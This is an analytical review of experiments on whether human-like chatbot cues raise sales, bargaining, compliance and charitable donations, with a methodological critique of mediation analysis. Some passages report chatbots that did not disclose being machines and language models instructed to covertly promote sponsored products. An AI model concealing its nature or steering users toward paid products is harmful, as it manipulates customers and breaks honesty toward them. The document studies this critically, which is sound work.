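However, the evidence for this is weak. The estimate for the plain chatbot depends on a single seller, who must have accepted a below-average offer because the estimate is negative. The estimate for the three cues depends on about six sellers. The second experiment could have provided a better test, but Schanke and colleagues report only the effect on completed deals.

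The individual cues also fit the explanation poorly. Delayed replies clearly increased customers' sensitivity to the offer, but humour had no effect on it. If customers bargained because the chatbot seemed human, humour should have had some effect too. Slow replies may simply give people more time to consider the price. The experiment did not measure whether customers thought the offer was fair or felt they were negotiating, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

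### Whether buyers know it is a machine

Schanke and colleagues tested a case that neither version of the retailer's social presence cue covers, a chatbot that has a human manner but openly says it is a machine. In a test with 52 paid workers, they replaced the human name of their most human-like version with "Customer Service Chatbot". The workers liked it slightly more (*p* < 0.10). The researchers conclude that the sales gains they found do not depend on hiding what the chatbot is.

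This conclusion goes too far, because liking a chatbot in a paid task differs from completing a deal with it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, summarises a field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues (2019). Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but disclosing it before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%. These chatbots spoke aloud, and people who believe they are hearing a human voice may react more strongly to the disclosure than people reading text.

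Tannenbaum's own trial suggests that customers now buy from an AI that identifies itself. It covered 100 websites and 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. Some visitors could chat with Javo, a language model trained on millions of sales conversations, and others with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both used the same greeting and the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no assistant. On 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.3% of people who chatted with Javo bought something, compared with 11.2% of those who chatted with staff.

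Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. The comparison with staff is also imperfect, because shoppers who dislike AI could have avoided the chat after seeing the notice, leaving a more willing group. Since every AI conversation carried the notice, the trial can't show how many sales the notice prevented, but it evidently did not stop people from buying.

### Purchases and investments with language models

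The same trial shows that what happens in a conversation can affect sales. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo converted 22% more into customers than GPT-5.2, although both had identical tools and instructions. Javo may have been warmer, or better at finding out what customers needed and answering their objections. Tannenbaum did not vary human-like cues separately, so it is unclear whether style contributed to the difference.

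Other large sales experiments also don't isolate the effect of a chatbot's style. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports randomised trials of AI tools in online retail. According to Columbia Business School, a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. This figure measures the effect of having the chatbot, so a company can't infer from it that a friendlier one would sell more.

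Persuading someone to choose a product is easier than persuading them to pay for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five leading language models helped people choose a product, and the researchers told some of the models to promote sponsored ones. More than half of participants chose a sponsored product even when a notice warned them that the chatbot would promote certain items. Participants then decided whether to keep their product or take cash. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions, although the researchers had predicted that conversations would increase sales.

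The models influenced which option people chose when all the options were free, but had no clear effect on whether people kept the product when that meant giving up cash. The experiment varied persuasion rather than human-like style, but it is quite possible that the effect of style would also be weaker when people have to give up money.

An adviser doesn't seem to need to be human to influence financial decisions either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Advice from real people, who had a financial incentive to persuade, influenced choices significantly less. This suggests that seeming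 human isn't the main source of persuasive power, although the people may have made worse arguments, which could outweigh any advantage of being human.

### Effects at higher cost

The effect of human-like cues does not shrink steadily as users are asked to give more. The table lists the experiments that varied these cues, ordered roughly by how much users had to give.

| What the user gives | Experiment | Effect of the human-like version |
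|---|---|---|
| A click on "Yes" | Adam and colleagues | agreement rose from 63% to 84% |
| Comforting words | Li and colleagues | more comfort |
| Changed habits at home | *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* | no significant difference |
| Personal details and used clothes, in return for cash | Schanke and colleagues, second experiment | completed deals rose by about 5 points |
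| Points worth real money | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | no difference |

Because few customers completed a deal in the first place, a gain of 5 percentage points may be a large relative increase, even though it is much smaller than a gain of 21. If 5% of customers sold their clothes to the plain chatbot, for example, 5 more points would double the number of deals. The retail result is therefore evidence that human-like cues can influence decisions that involve money, not just free clicks, at least in one shop in 2019.

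The retail result and the result of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game conflict on what happens when more is at stake. Both studies used real consequences, but the trust game was far more precise. Unlike the game's players, the retailer's customers were dealing with an established shop and had not been warned about the chatbot's motives, so they needed less trust to go ahead.

The customers who sold old clothes received money and gave up personal details, some time and things they no longer wanted. Someone who buys a sofa on a chatbot's advice can lose several hundred dollars, so the gain in completed deals is poor evidence of how that person would react to a human name and a friendly manner.

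## Donations to charity

A donor gets no goods or money in return and has to trust the charity to spend the gift well. If a human-like chatbot makes people more trusting or more generous, the effect should appear in fundraising. But many experiments on fundraising chatbots measure only how willing people say they are to give, and others let people give away a prize they will probably never win.

### Benji and the $10 prize

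In the experiment by Novozhilova and colleagues, 76 students talked to a chatbot that represented an animal charity. Some used a version named Benji, which had a robot avatar and a life story, and others used a plain version. Each version made a logical appeal to some students and an emotional appeal to others. A researcher typed the replies, so the results did not depend on how well a program understood the students. The students had a chance of winning $10 and said how much of it they would donate.

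Benji did not raise donations, but 62 of the 76 students (81.6%) offered the full $10 and could not have offered more. If equal numbers used each chatbot, the difference in how many offered the full amount would be statistically significant only if at least 11 of the 14 who offered less had used the same one. The margin of error for the gap between the two chatbots is about 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect that a charity would care about.

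Novozhilova and colleagues also estimated the effect of the cues in a regression that included the interaction between the cues and the appeal. With the usual coding, the coefficient for the cues in such a model is their effect under the baseline appeal, not their average effect across both appeals. Suppose students who heard the logical appeal offered $9.00 to the plain chatbot and $8.40 to Benji, while those who heard the emotional appeal offered $8.60 and $9.20. If the logical appeal is the baseline, the coefficient for Benji is −$0.60, although Benji's average effect is zero. A non-significant coefficient of this kind depends mainly on the half of the sample that heard the baseline appeal, and it is not evidence that the cues made no difference overall.

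Novozhilova and colleagues state in their abstract that personifying the chatbot made people perceive it as more human-like. Supporting this claim requires Benji to score higher than the plain chatbot that made the same appeal. Comparing Benji making an emotional appeal with the plain chatbot making a logical one would mix the effects of the cues and the appeal. Each pairwise test also compares only about 19 people with 19 others, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The cues in the financial-adviser experiment had effects of less than 0.2. The claim about perceived humanness is therefore tentative, and if the cues did not make Benji seem more human, the experiment could hardly test how seeming human affects donations.

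Students' perceptions of the chatbot were worse in one condition, and Novozhilova and colleagues conclude that people prefer a plain chatbot with a logical appeal. The difference could be due to chance, because so few people saw each version, or to the wording of one script. The researchers also tested whether the cues affected donations by changing people's perceptions of the chatbot, and found no significant indirect effect. This is weak evidence against an indirect effect, because perceptions cannot predict donations well when nearly everyone offers the same amount.

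### Lena and the €5 voucher

Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Do you Feel a Connection?*, ran a similar test with a working chatbot that gave information about UNICEF. Their 134 usable participants came from personal networks and social media and had an average age of 25. Participants had to read about at least three areas of UNICEF's work. The chatbot then invited them to enter a raffle for one of six €5 shopping vouchers and asked whether they would donate the voucher's value.

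The human-like version was called Lena and had a cartoon portrait. It called itself "I", used emojis and phrases such as "great, I'm glad to hear that", and paused as if typing. The plain version had few or no such cues.

| Outcome | Plain chatbot (58 people) | Lena (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness (nine-point scale) | 4.50 | 5.51 |
| Social presence (seven-point scale) | 1.90 | 2.70 |
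| Agreed to donate | 43 (74%) | 53 (70%) |

People clearly noticed Lena's cues, which raised perceived humanness by about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly twice as much as the cues in the trust game did. Yet slightly fewer people agreed to donate, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer donors to 11 points more, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a gain of five or ten points remains possible.

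The experiment had less of a ceiling problem than the one with Benji, since more than a quarter of participants declined. But if all 134 people entered the raffle, each had about a 4.5% chance of winning, so a promise to donate €5 cost only about 22 cents on average. Some participants may also have wanted to look generous in a study run by people they knew. People asked to donate €5 of their own money might respond differently to Lena.

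### Intended and actual giving

People can overstate their generosity when they answer hypothetical questions, because they don't have to give any money. Researchers who use such questions often accept that the amounts are too high but expect differences between versions of a chatbot to carry over to real donations. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) defend their use of imaginary money this way in *The Bots of Persuasion*, citing earlier research on digital donation appeals.

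The argument works if every version inflates people's answers by the same amount. But if human-like cues lead people to make promises they do not keep, as the belief that Jessie was a person may have done, a study of intentions will show a gain in intended donations that the charity never receives.

Genç and colleagues had 360 people in the EU and Britain talk for three minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It was always called Alex and raised money for an invented wildlife charity. The researchers varied its language to make eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

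The amounts donated did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). The contrast between emotional and rational language, which is closest to the choice between a human-like and a plain style, also had no significant effect on donations. This may be partly because people did not always notice the difference. In a separate check with 193 people, only 38% of those who met the pessimistic, submissive and rational Alex described its reasoning as rational. However, people rated the rational versions as more competent, by 0.36 points.

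The pessimistic versions, which dwelt on loss and death, scored 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. Going by those links, pessimism should have reduced donations by about €0.55. Instead, people tended to donate slightly more with the pessimistic versions, although the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

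Genç and colleagues suggest that the gloomy conversations put people in a bad mood, which they tried to relieve by doing something good. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the small difference in donations may not be real. Still, a charity that chose its chatbot by trust ratings alone would have picked an optimistic version, which raised no more imaginary money than a pessimistic one and possibly less. Real donors might react differently to a chatbot that upsets them, for example by closing the chat.

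### Emotion, empathy and small requests

Some studies do find that people say they are more willing to donate when a chatbot uses emotional language. In *Artificial emotions for charity collection* (2023), 593 people in the United States talked to a chatbot that either gave factual information or disclosed human-like emotions. Those who talked to the emotional chatbot reported greater willingness to donate. In a statistical model, perceived humanness and social presence accounted for part of the increase, as the designers' theory predicts. The experiment measured willingness with a questionnaire, so it does not show that the emotional chatbot would have raised more money.

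For *Effect of AI chatbot empathy and identity disclosure on willingness to donate*, Park, Yim and colleagues (2023) had 496 American adults talk with one of six AI chatbots about a fundraising event. The chatbot gave information only, showed that it understood feelings (cognitive empathy), or showed that it shared them (affective empathy). The interface presented it as either a chatbot or a human. Neither empathy nor displayed identity had a significant overall effect on willingness to donate, but the effect of empathy depended on the displayed identity. The relevant result for a charity that has to disclose its chatbot is therefore the one for the chatbot label.

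The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, partly because disclosing one's own emotions differs from responding to someone else's. The experiment on emotional disclosure was also more sensitive. It compared two groups of roughly 300 people and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, while Park and colleagues had about 165 people for each level of empathy and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.31 or more. A small benefit could therefore have been statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

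Changing the request may be easier than changing the chatbot's personality. *Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising* (2024) tested a technique in which a fundraiser tells people that even a tiny gift would help, which removes the excuse of being unable to afford a donation. The researchers randomly assigned 609 people to a chatbot with no picture, a robot picture or a human picture, and to a message with or without the technique.

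The message about small gifts made people more willing to donate. The researchers attribute this partly to guilt, concern about looking mean and a stronger sense that the charity needed help. They also report that the part of the effect that came from this sense of need varied with perceived humanness, which reflects people's impressions rather than the pictures they saw. The abstract attributes the increased willingness to the message, not to a human face.

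Again, participants rated their willingness to give but gave no money. This matters a good deal for this technique, because telling people that a penny will help could persuade more of them to give but lower the average gift. A willingness scale cannot show whether the charity would raise more or less money. For example, if 20 of 100 people give $10 each, the charity receives $200. If the new message persuades 30 to give but they give only $5 each, it receives $150.

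### Why a chatbot might raise less than a person

Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2022), in *How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving*, look for an explanation in moral judgement. They start from a theory that people make moral decisions through both an emotional reaction and a more deliberate weighing of consequences. According to the summary in *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025), people who deal with AI weigh costs and benefits more than those who deal with a person, and this utilitarian thinking lowers their intention to donate.

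Weighing costs and benefits would not necessarily make people less generous. Someone who calculates that $10 will buy a child a month of school meals may see that as a good reason to give. A drop in generosity is more plausible when an appeal relies on sympathy or a feeling of duty. Like other comparisons between chatbots and people, this one does not show that a more human-like chatbot would recover the lost donations.

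*When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* proposes that the wording of an appeal should suit the speaker. In its first two experiments, people in China imagined visiting a charity's website and saw messages from either an AI or a human employee. The human employee had a portrait and a typing indicator. Abstract messages described the project's purpose, such as creating "a sustainable, greener planet for future generations". Concrete messages explained what the charity would do, such as planting a million saplings in the Kubuqi Desert and sending two forestry workers to check on them.

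The table shows average intention to donate on a seven-point scale.

| Project | AI, abstract | AI, concrete | Human, abstract | Human, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting trees (277 people) | 5.59 | 5.95 | 5.72 | 5.48 |
| Helping poor pupils (299 people) | 5.15 | 5.94 | 5.51 | 5.31 |

Concrete wording increased people's intention to donate when the AI used it, but made no significant difference when the human did. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI follows its programming and has no values of its own, which makes it less credible when it talks about hope and future generations. In Seitz's study of healthcare chatbots, people similarly found an offer of help more authentic than a claim to feel sorry.

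With concrete wording, the AI's averages were higher than the human's in both experiments. A charity that has to tell donors they are talking to AI may therefore lose little by doing so if the chatbot sticks to plans and figures. This fits Novozhilova and colleagues' small experiment, in which people preferred a plain chatbot with a logical appeal. The emotional-disclosure experiment points the other way, so it is too early to advise charities to avoid emotional language altogether.

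A later experiment in the same paper found that a more human-like appearance reduced the disadvantage of abstract messages from an AI. The researchers think that a human-like appearance makes people more likely to believe that the AI has intentions and can talk about values. If so, a human-like picture is useful mainly to a charity that wants its chatbot to make abstract appeals, and that charity could change the message instead.

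All these results concern intentions, and the averages are suspiciously high. Every group scored above 5 out of 7, while only 45% of the people who talked to Jessie gave anything. Participants also read prepared messages, and in the second experiment the questions were scripted too. A donor who doubts the charity would ask other questions, and a real chatbot might not have such precise answers.

### Giving real money

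Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured real donations, but the amounts were very small and participants did not talk to a chatbot. In two experiments with 658 and 642 people, participants read six social media posts asking for donations to charities, which in the first experiment were cancer charities. They could keep a $0.10 bonus or share it with the charities. Participants did not know that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the rest.

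Posts by the language model received significantly more money in both experiments, though the differences were small. The human writers in the first experiment were students and graduates in the behavioural sciences. Those in the second were members of the public, who could earn more by writing successful appeals. None were professional fundraisers, so the model may have less of an advantage over those who work for large charities.

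Some posts addressed a particular kind of reader, such as an older, religious, right-leaning man. In the second experiment, posts that fitted the reader raised more money than general ones. In the first, posts written for a different kind of reader raised less. A charity that misjudges its donors could therefore lose money by personalising its appeals.

The extra money may have come from other charities rather than from participants themselves, because all six charities competed for the same ten cents. The experiments show that the model's wording attracted a larger share of donations, but it is less clear whether the wording increased the total.

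Participants did not know who had written the posts, so the model's advantage must have come from the text and not from a human name, a portrait or the impression of a friendly partner. A chatbot built on a good language model may also raise more money because it makes better arguments. If a charity introduced such a chatbot and gave it a human name at the same time, it could easily mistake the name for the cause of the increase.

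Caffier and colleagues also mention a 2024 preprint by White and colleagues, in which personalised conversations with a language model led to higher donations than impersonal conversations about an unrelated topic. This suggests that a fundraising conversation can increase donations, but it does not isolate the effect of a human-like manner, because the conversations differed in both topic and personalisation.

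A trial at the University of Bern should provide better evidence on donations made in a chat. Dadic and colleagues (2025) registered the plan, *Donations in the digital age*, in November. Participants first earn money by counting zeros, a dull task meant to make the money feel like their own. They then decide how much of it to give to a well-known charity, using an ordinary online form, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology or a live chat with a person. The researchers tell them truthfully which one they are using and offer ways to check, such as asking the chatbot for a poem.

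Dadic and colleagues expect both kinds of chat to raise more than the form, because people want to make a good impression, and they expect the human to raise more than the chatbot. They planned to finish collecting data by the end of January 2026 and the whole project by February 2027. In May 2026 the registry still listed the trial as "in development" and showed no results.

The trial will not settle whether designers should add human-like cues, because it tests only one type of chatbot. If the chatbot raises more than the form, the reason could be its manner or simply that people have to answer someone. The researchers calculated that they need 184 people per condition to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and the planned sample of 519 is slightly too small for that. The trial may also miss a smaller effect, which could still matter to a large charity.

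### Helping the chatbot itself

The title of Novozhilova and colleagues' paper asks whether people will donate money "to a chatbot", but the money was for animals. Li and colleagues similarly list donations to chatbots that represent refugees as an example of kindness towards chatbots, although the donors presumably wanted to help the refugees. Someone can feel sorry for a chatbot without caring about its charity, and an irritating chatbot may still represent a charity they support.

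In Li and colleagues' own image-labelling experiment, the chatbot itself was in trouble, and participants comforted it modestly more when it had a human name and picture. The researchers scored messages from 1 to 9, with scores up to 3 for messages that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings. They analysed the logarithms of the scores. Converted back, the typical score was about 2.9 for Jamie, the human version, and 2.4 for AI-Bot-002. Both scores fall within the range for ignoring or denying the chatbot's feelings, so the versions differed mostly in how indifferent participants were.

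The version that combined the human name and picture with emotional wording and emojis did better, with a typical score of about 4.4, which corresponds to limited sympathy. Nine participants, all in that group, said they had comforted the chatbot because it felt like a real person. Others refused on principle, and one wrote, "It's not alive, it doesn't need to be comforted."

The human name and picture also increased people's reported sympathy for the chatbot (4.3 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), and emotional wording had a larger effect (4.8 against 3.3). In Li and colleagues' statistical model, this sympathy is linked to a greater willingness to help, for example by correcting a wrong label. Participants who wanted to do well also had a selfish reason to correct the chatbot, because an image counted as a success only if both the participant and the chatbot labelled it correctly. One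 participant mentioned empathy but added that they would be "happier if it functioned well".

Sympathy for the chatbot might still carry over to the charity it represents. Genç and colleagues asked people how close they felt to Alex, the wildlife fundraiser, and each extra point of closeness went with about €1 more in donations. However, participants rated their closeness after deciding how much to give, so a generous decision may have made them feel closer to Alex. Caring about animals may also have led people both to feel closer to Alex and to give more, in which case making the chatbot more likeable would not increase donations.

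## Do perceptions cause the change in behaviour?

Some chatbots with human-like cues got more people to agree to a request or complete a deal, but the cues may have worked without changing how human the chatbot seemed. Researchers usually use a mediation model to test whether a perception led to the change in behaviour, as Adam and colleagues did for Alex, the bank's chatbot.

### The standard model

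A simple mediation model has a cue *X*, a perception *M* and a behaviour *Y*. In the bank experiment, *X* is 1 for people who chatted with Alex and 0 for people who used the plain version, *M* is a person's social presence score, and *Y* is whether the person agreed to the request. Researchers estimate two equations:

*M* = *i*₁ + *aX* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c′X* + *bM* + *e*₂

The constants *i*₁ and *i*₂ are the starting levels of the perception and the behaviour, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for everything else that influences them. The coefficient *a* is the effect of the cue on the perception. The coefficient *b* is the difference in behaviour between people who used the same version but whose perceptions differ by one point. The direct effect, *c′*, is the difference in behaviour between the versions among people with equal perceptions.

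The indirect effect is the product *ab*. Suppose a human-like fundraiser raises social presence by 2 points, and people donate 30 cents more for each extra point. The indirect effect is then 60 cents. If the human-like version raises donations by $1 in total, the direct effect is the other 40 cents. In ordinary linear regression, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect.

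Researchers usually calculate the confidence interval for *ab* by bootstrapping, because the product of two estimates often has a lopsided distribution. They draw a new sample of the same size from the participants, putting each person back after every draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They estimate *ab* in the new sample and repeat the process thousands of times by computer. In the simplest version, the interval is the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrapping shows how much the estimate would vary with different participants. It can't show whether *b* measures cause and effect, because any bias in the original sample carries over to every new one.

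Because participants are randomly assigned to see the cue or not, the cue's effect on perceptions (*a*) and its total effect on the outcome can be interpreted as causal. The relationship between perceptions and the outcome (*b*) cannot, because perceptions were not randomly assigned. The same problem affects the cue's direct effect (*c′*), because its estimate depends on *b*.

*Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) explains the difficulty by defining the indirect effect for one person. Let *M*(1) be the social presence someone would feel with Alex and *M*(0) what they would feel with the plain chatbot. For someone who uses Alex, the indirect effect on behaviour *Y* is *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0)). The second term is what this person would do after chatting with Alex but feeling only as much social presence as the plain chatbot would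 have produced. Researchers never observe anyone in that situation, so they have to infer the second term from other people.

The inference is valid under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which requires differences in perception to be as good as random among people who used the same version and have the same measured background characteristics. Imai and colleagues prove that without this assumption, when the perception and the behaviour are both yes-or-no variables, an experiment that randomises only the cue cannot even establish whether the average indirect effect is positive or negative.

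### Social presence in the bank experiment

Adam and colleagues used 5,000 bootstrap samples. Agreement was a yes-or-no outcome, so they used logistic regression, whose coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. The value of *b* in the table is the indirect effect divided by *a*.

| Quantity | Estimate | Does random assignment support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the cues on social presence (*a*) | 1.255 points out of 7 | yes, apart from the exclusions |
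| Link between social presence and agreeing (*b*) | about 0.52 per point | no |
| Indirect effect (*ab*) | 0.649 (95% interval 0.155 to 1.289) | no |
| Direct effect (*c′*) | 0.812, not significant | no |
| Total effect | 1.380 | yes, apart from the exclusions |

The cues increased people's sense of social presence by about 0.8 standard deviations. Each extra point of social presence was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of complying. Adam and colleagues conclude from the indirect effect that the cues increased compliance by increasing social presence.

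The order of events is a problem for this conclusion. People clicked "Yes" or "No" before they rated social presence, so their answer could have influenced the rating. Adam and colleagues themselves explain the foot-in-the-door technique by arguing that people often act first and then form attitudes that fit what they have done. By the same reasoning, someone who had just agreed to help Alex might conclude that the conversation had been warm and personal. The study also required everybody to fill in a questionnaire about the chatbot, and some people who had refused may have been irritated enough by this to give lower ratings.

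The direct effect was not significant once social presence was in the model. Researchers sometimes call this "full mediation", meaning that the perception accounts for the whole effect. But here the estimated direct effect is larger than the indirect one. If its standard error is similar to that of the total effect (0.49), the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.78, or an odds ratio between 0.9 and 5.9. The direct effect could therefore be zero, or larger than the estimated total. If a non-significant direct effect counts as full mediation, small studies are also more likely to find it, because they more easily miss a direct effect.

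The indirect and direct effects also don't add up to the total effect, since they sum to 1.461 and the total is 1.380. This is not necessarily a mistake, because in logistic regression they don't have to match. Suppose half of a bank's customers are obliging and half are busy. The human-like chatbot raises agreement from 80% to 94% among the obliging customers and from 20% to 50% among the busy ones, an odds ratio of 4 in each group. Among all customers, agreement rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of only 2.6. The coefficient for a cue can therefore change when researchers add another predictor of agreement to the model, even if that predictor has nothing to do with how the cue works. For the same reason, 0.649 divided by 1.380 is not a meaningful measure of how much of the effect social presence explains. Converting all the effects into percentage points of agreement would avoid this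 problem, but not the one with *b*.

### An indirect effect without mediation

An invented case shows how badly the model can mislead. Let *U* be how friendly a user is, and suppose that perception and behaviour follow these equations:

*M* = *X* + *U* + *e*₁

*Y* = *X* + *U* + *e*₂

The three random terms *U*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent, and each has variance 1. Friendly people rate any chatbot as warmer and are also more willing to do what it asks. The cue raises both the perception and the behaviour by one point. But *M* doesn't appear in the equation for *Y*, so making the chatbot seem warmer without changing anything else would not change people's behaviour.

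Suppose a researcher fits the standard model without measuring friendliness. Among people who used the same version, *M* has a variance of 2, half from *U* and half from *e*₁. The perception and the behaviour share only *U*, so their covariance is 1 and the estimate of *b* is 0.5. Since *a* is 1, the estimated indirect effect is 0.5, half of the total effect of 1.

With 1,000 people, the 95% interval for this indirect effect would run from about 0.4 to 0.6. A larger study would only narrow the interval around the same wrong answer. The lecture notes *Topics III* use a similar simulation, with a hidden cause of both variables, to warn against judging mediation by how much an effect shrinks when researchers control for *M*.

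Most of the variation in perceptions may come from the users rather than the chatbot's design. In the financial-adviser experiment by Reani and colleagues, differences between designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanness. The rest was among people who used the same design, including measurement error. The study's model of trust and risk therefore depends almost entirely on variation that the experiment did not create.

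A mediation analysis in a randomised trial can also be entirely correlational. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between people's desire to connect socially and the social impact they reported from the chatbot. The study did not randomise the desire to connect, so even the first path, *a*, is a correlation. The analysis also averaged anthropomorphism and social impact over the same period, although participants had given ratings on days 7, 14 and 21. People who benefited socially may have come to see the chatbot as more human, rather than the reverse.

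Longer causal chains need more assumptions. *Artificial emotions for charity collection* reports that a chatbot's emotional disclosure raised perceived humanness, which raised social presence, which raised willingness to donate. Random assignment supports only the first link, from disclosure to perceived humanness. If a linear model includes every possible path, as such models usually do, it fits the data equally well with the two perceptions in reverse order, so the reported order comes from theory rather than the data.

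### The defence of mediation analysis

The invented case shows only what could have gone wrong at the bank. Adam and colleagues predicted the role of social presence from a theory backed by decades of earlier research, rather than picking it after searching through dozens of ratings. People also plausibly form an impression of a chatbot while they are talking to it, even if they report that impression later. Someone who rejects the analysis because of an unmeasured influence should be able to name one strong enough to matter.

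If a cue doesn't change a perception, that perception is unlikely to explain the cue's effect, whatever the value of *b*. For instance, the name David barely changed how human the financial adviser seemed, so perceived humanness is unlikely to explain any effect of the name. A perception could still explain an effect if the cue raises it in some people and lowers it in others.

Researchers can also control for characteristics that might influence both the perception and the behaviour. Adam and colleagues controlled for age, gender, interest in new technology, interest in banking products, use of digital assistants and a general tendency to trust others. The tendency to trust had a correlation of 0.21 with social presence, which suggests that a person's character does affect the rating, as in the invented case, so it was sensible to control for it.

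But controls work only as well as researchers measure them. If the researcher in the invented case measured friendliness perfectly, controlling for it would reduce *b* to zero. If half of the variation in the friendliness questionnaire were noise, *b* would fall only from 1/2 to 1/3, and the researcher would still find an indirect effect. Other influences arise during the chat. For example, Alex's small talk may have made the conversation longer, which could change both social presence and people's patience for a questionnaire. Imai and colleagues point out that the usual adjustments cannot deal with influences that arise after the treatment, even when researchers have measured them.

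A sensitivity analysis addresses influences that nobody measured. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) describes it as calculating how far the assumption would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. In a linear model, researchers can express the size of that error as a correlation between the unmeasured influences on the perception and those on the behaviour. The indirect effect falls to zero when this correlation equals the one between perception and behaviour among people who used the same version, which is 0.5 in the invented case.

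A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain away a result, so readers can judge whether such an influence is likely. A correlation of 0.5 would require a strong shared cause, while a very weak one could produce the correlation of 0.12 between finding Jessie sincere and donating. Adam and colleagues do not report a sensitivity analysis, so readers cannot make this judgement about their result.

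Another reasonable approach is to report links between perceptions without calling them effects. In an experiment on an AI assistant, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) treats the effects of the randomly assigned features as causal, but treats the links between judgements as associations when people made those judgements at the same time.

### Measuring the perception earlier

The simplest improvement would be to ask about social presence before the chatbot makes its request, so that people's response to the request could not affect their rating. Novozhilova and colleagues also asked about perceptions after people had decided how much to donate, so asking earlier would have made their null indirect effects easier to interpret.

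However, asking people how warm a chatbot seems may make them think about its warmth when they otherwise wouldn't. Rating the chatbot is also a small favour, like the bank's star rating, and could make people more willing to agree to a larger one. To check for these effects, researchers could give the early questions to a random half of participants and compare how many in each half comply.

One of the experiments with Jamie, the camera company's chatbot, did measure customers' expectations, the proposed mediator, before the conversation. Their stated intention to buy therefore can't have shaped their expectations, but a shared cause, such as general optimism about companies, could have shaped both. In the invented case, the indirect effect would still be 0.5 if *M* were measured a week before *Y*.

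### Changing the perception by a second route

Researchers can test what a perception does by trying to change it separately from the cue, ideally by setting it to a chosen level. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Knoch and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region of the brain while people decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game. Researchers have no similar way to set a bank customer's sense of social presence.

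Researchers can nudge a perception up or down. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes an encouragement design with six groups. The experimenter randomly assigns one of two versions of the treatment and, separately, tries to raise the mediator (the factor through which the treatment may work), tries to lower it, or does nothing. The paper's example is a study of whether news stories about immigration change opinions by making readers anxious. A writing task could be used to raise anxiety.

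A chatbot experiment might have some people first read an article about users who grew fond of their chatbots, others read one about how language models predict words, and the rest read nothing. Suppose the first article raises social presence by half a point and agreement with a later request by 5 percentage points. If it affects agreement only through social presence, each extra point of social presence raises agreement by 10 percentage points. This figure applies to people whose perception the article changed, who may differ from everyone else.

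The condition that the nudge has no other effect is hard to meet. An article about affection could put readers in a generous mood, and an article about word prediction could make them doubt the chatbot's answers. Weak nudges also give imprecise estimates. The trust game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave a precise estimate of the cues' effect on the amount sent, but the cues raised perceived humanness only modestly. If we assume the cues affected the amount sent only through perceived humanness, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived humanness could change that amount by anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations.

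Even two successful experiments may not establish the whole chain. Imagine that a cue raises social presence by 3 points in half of users, and each extra point makes them 1 point less willing to comply. In the other half, the cue lowers social presence by 1 point, and each extra point of social presence makes them 3 points more willing. Both average effects are +1, which would suggest an indirect effect of +1, but the indirect effect is −3 in both halves. The numbers are extreme, but Imai and colleagues show that this can happen whenever people respond differently. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) similarly warns that experiments on mediators have problems of their own, although it considers them an improvement on analyses of non-experimental data.

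Some chatbot studies have instead varied what people are told about the chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave everyone the same conversational AI, which MIT News describes as an agent for mental health support, but told each person that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. This design separates the effect of beliefs about the chatbot from the effect of how its designers wrote it. But the main result is that people who *perceived* a caring motive found the AI more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. That comparison groups people by what they believed, not by what the researchers told them, so it has the same weakness as comparing people who thought Jessie was human with people who did not. Its outcomes are also ratings rather than measures of behaviour.

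The video experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing behaviour, because its follow-up measured how much people relied on faulty answers. But people who had watched the machine video may have relied on those answers less because the models seemed less human, or because the video taught them something about how models make mistakes.

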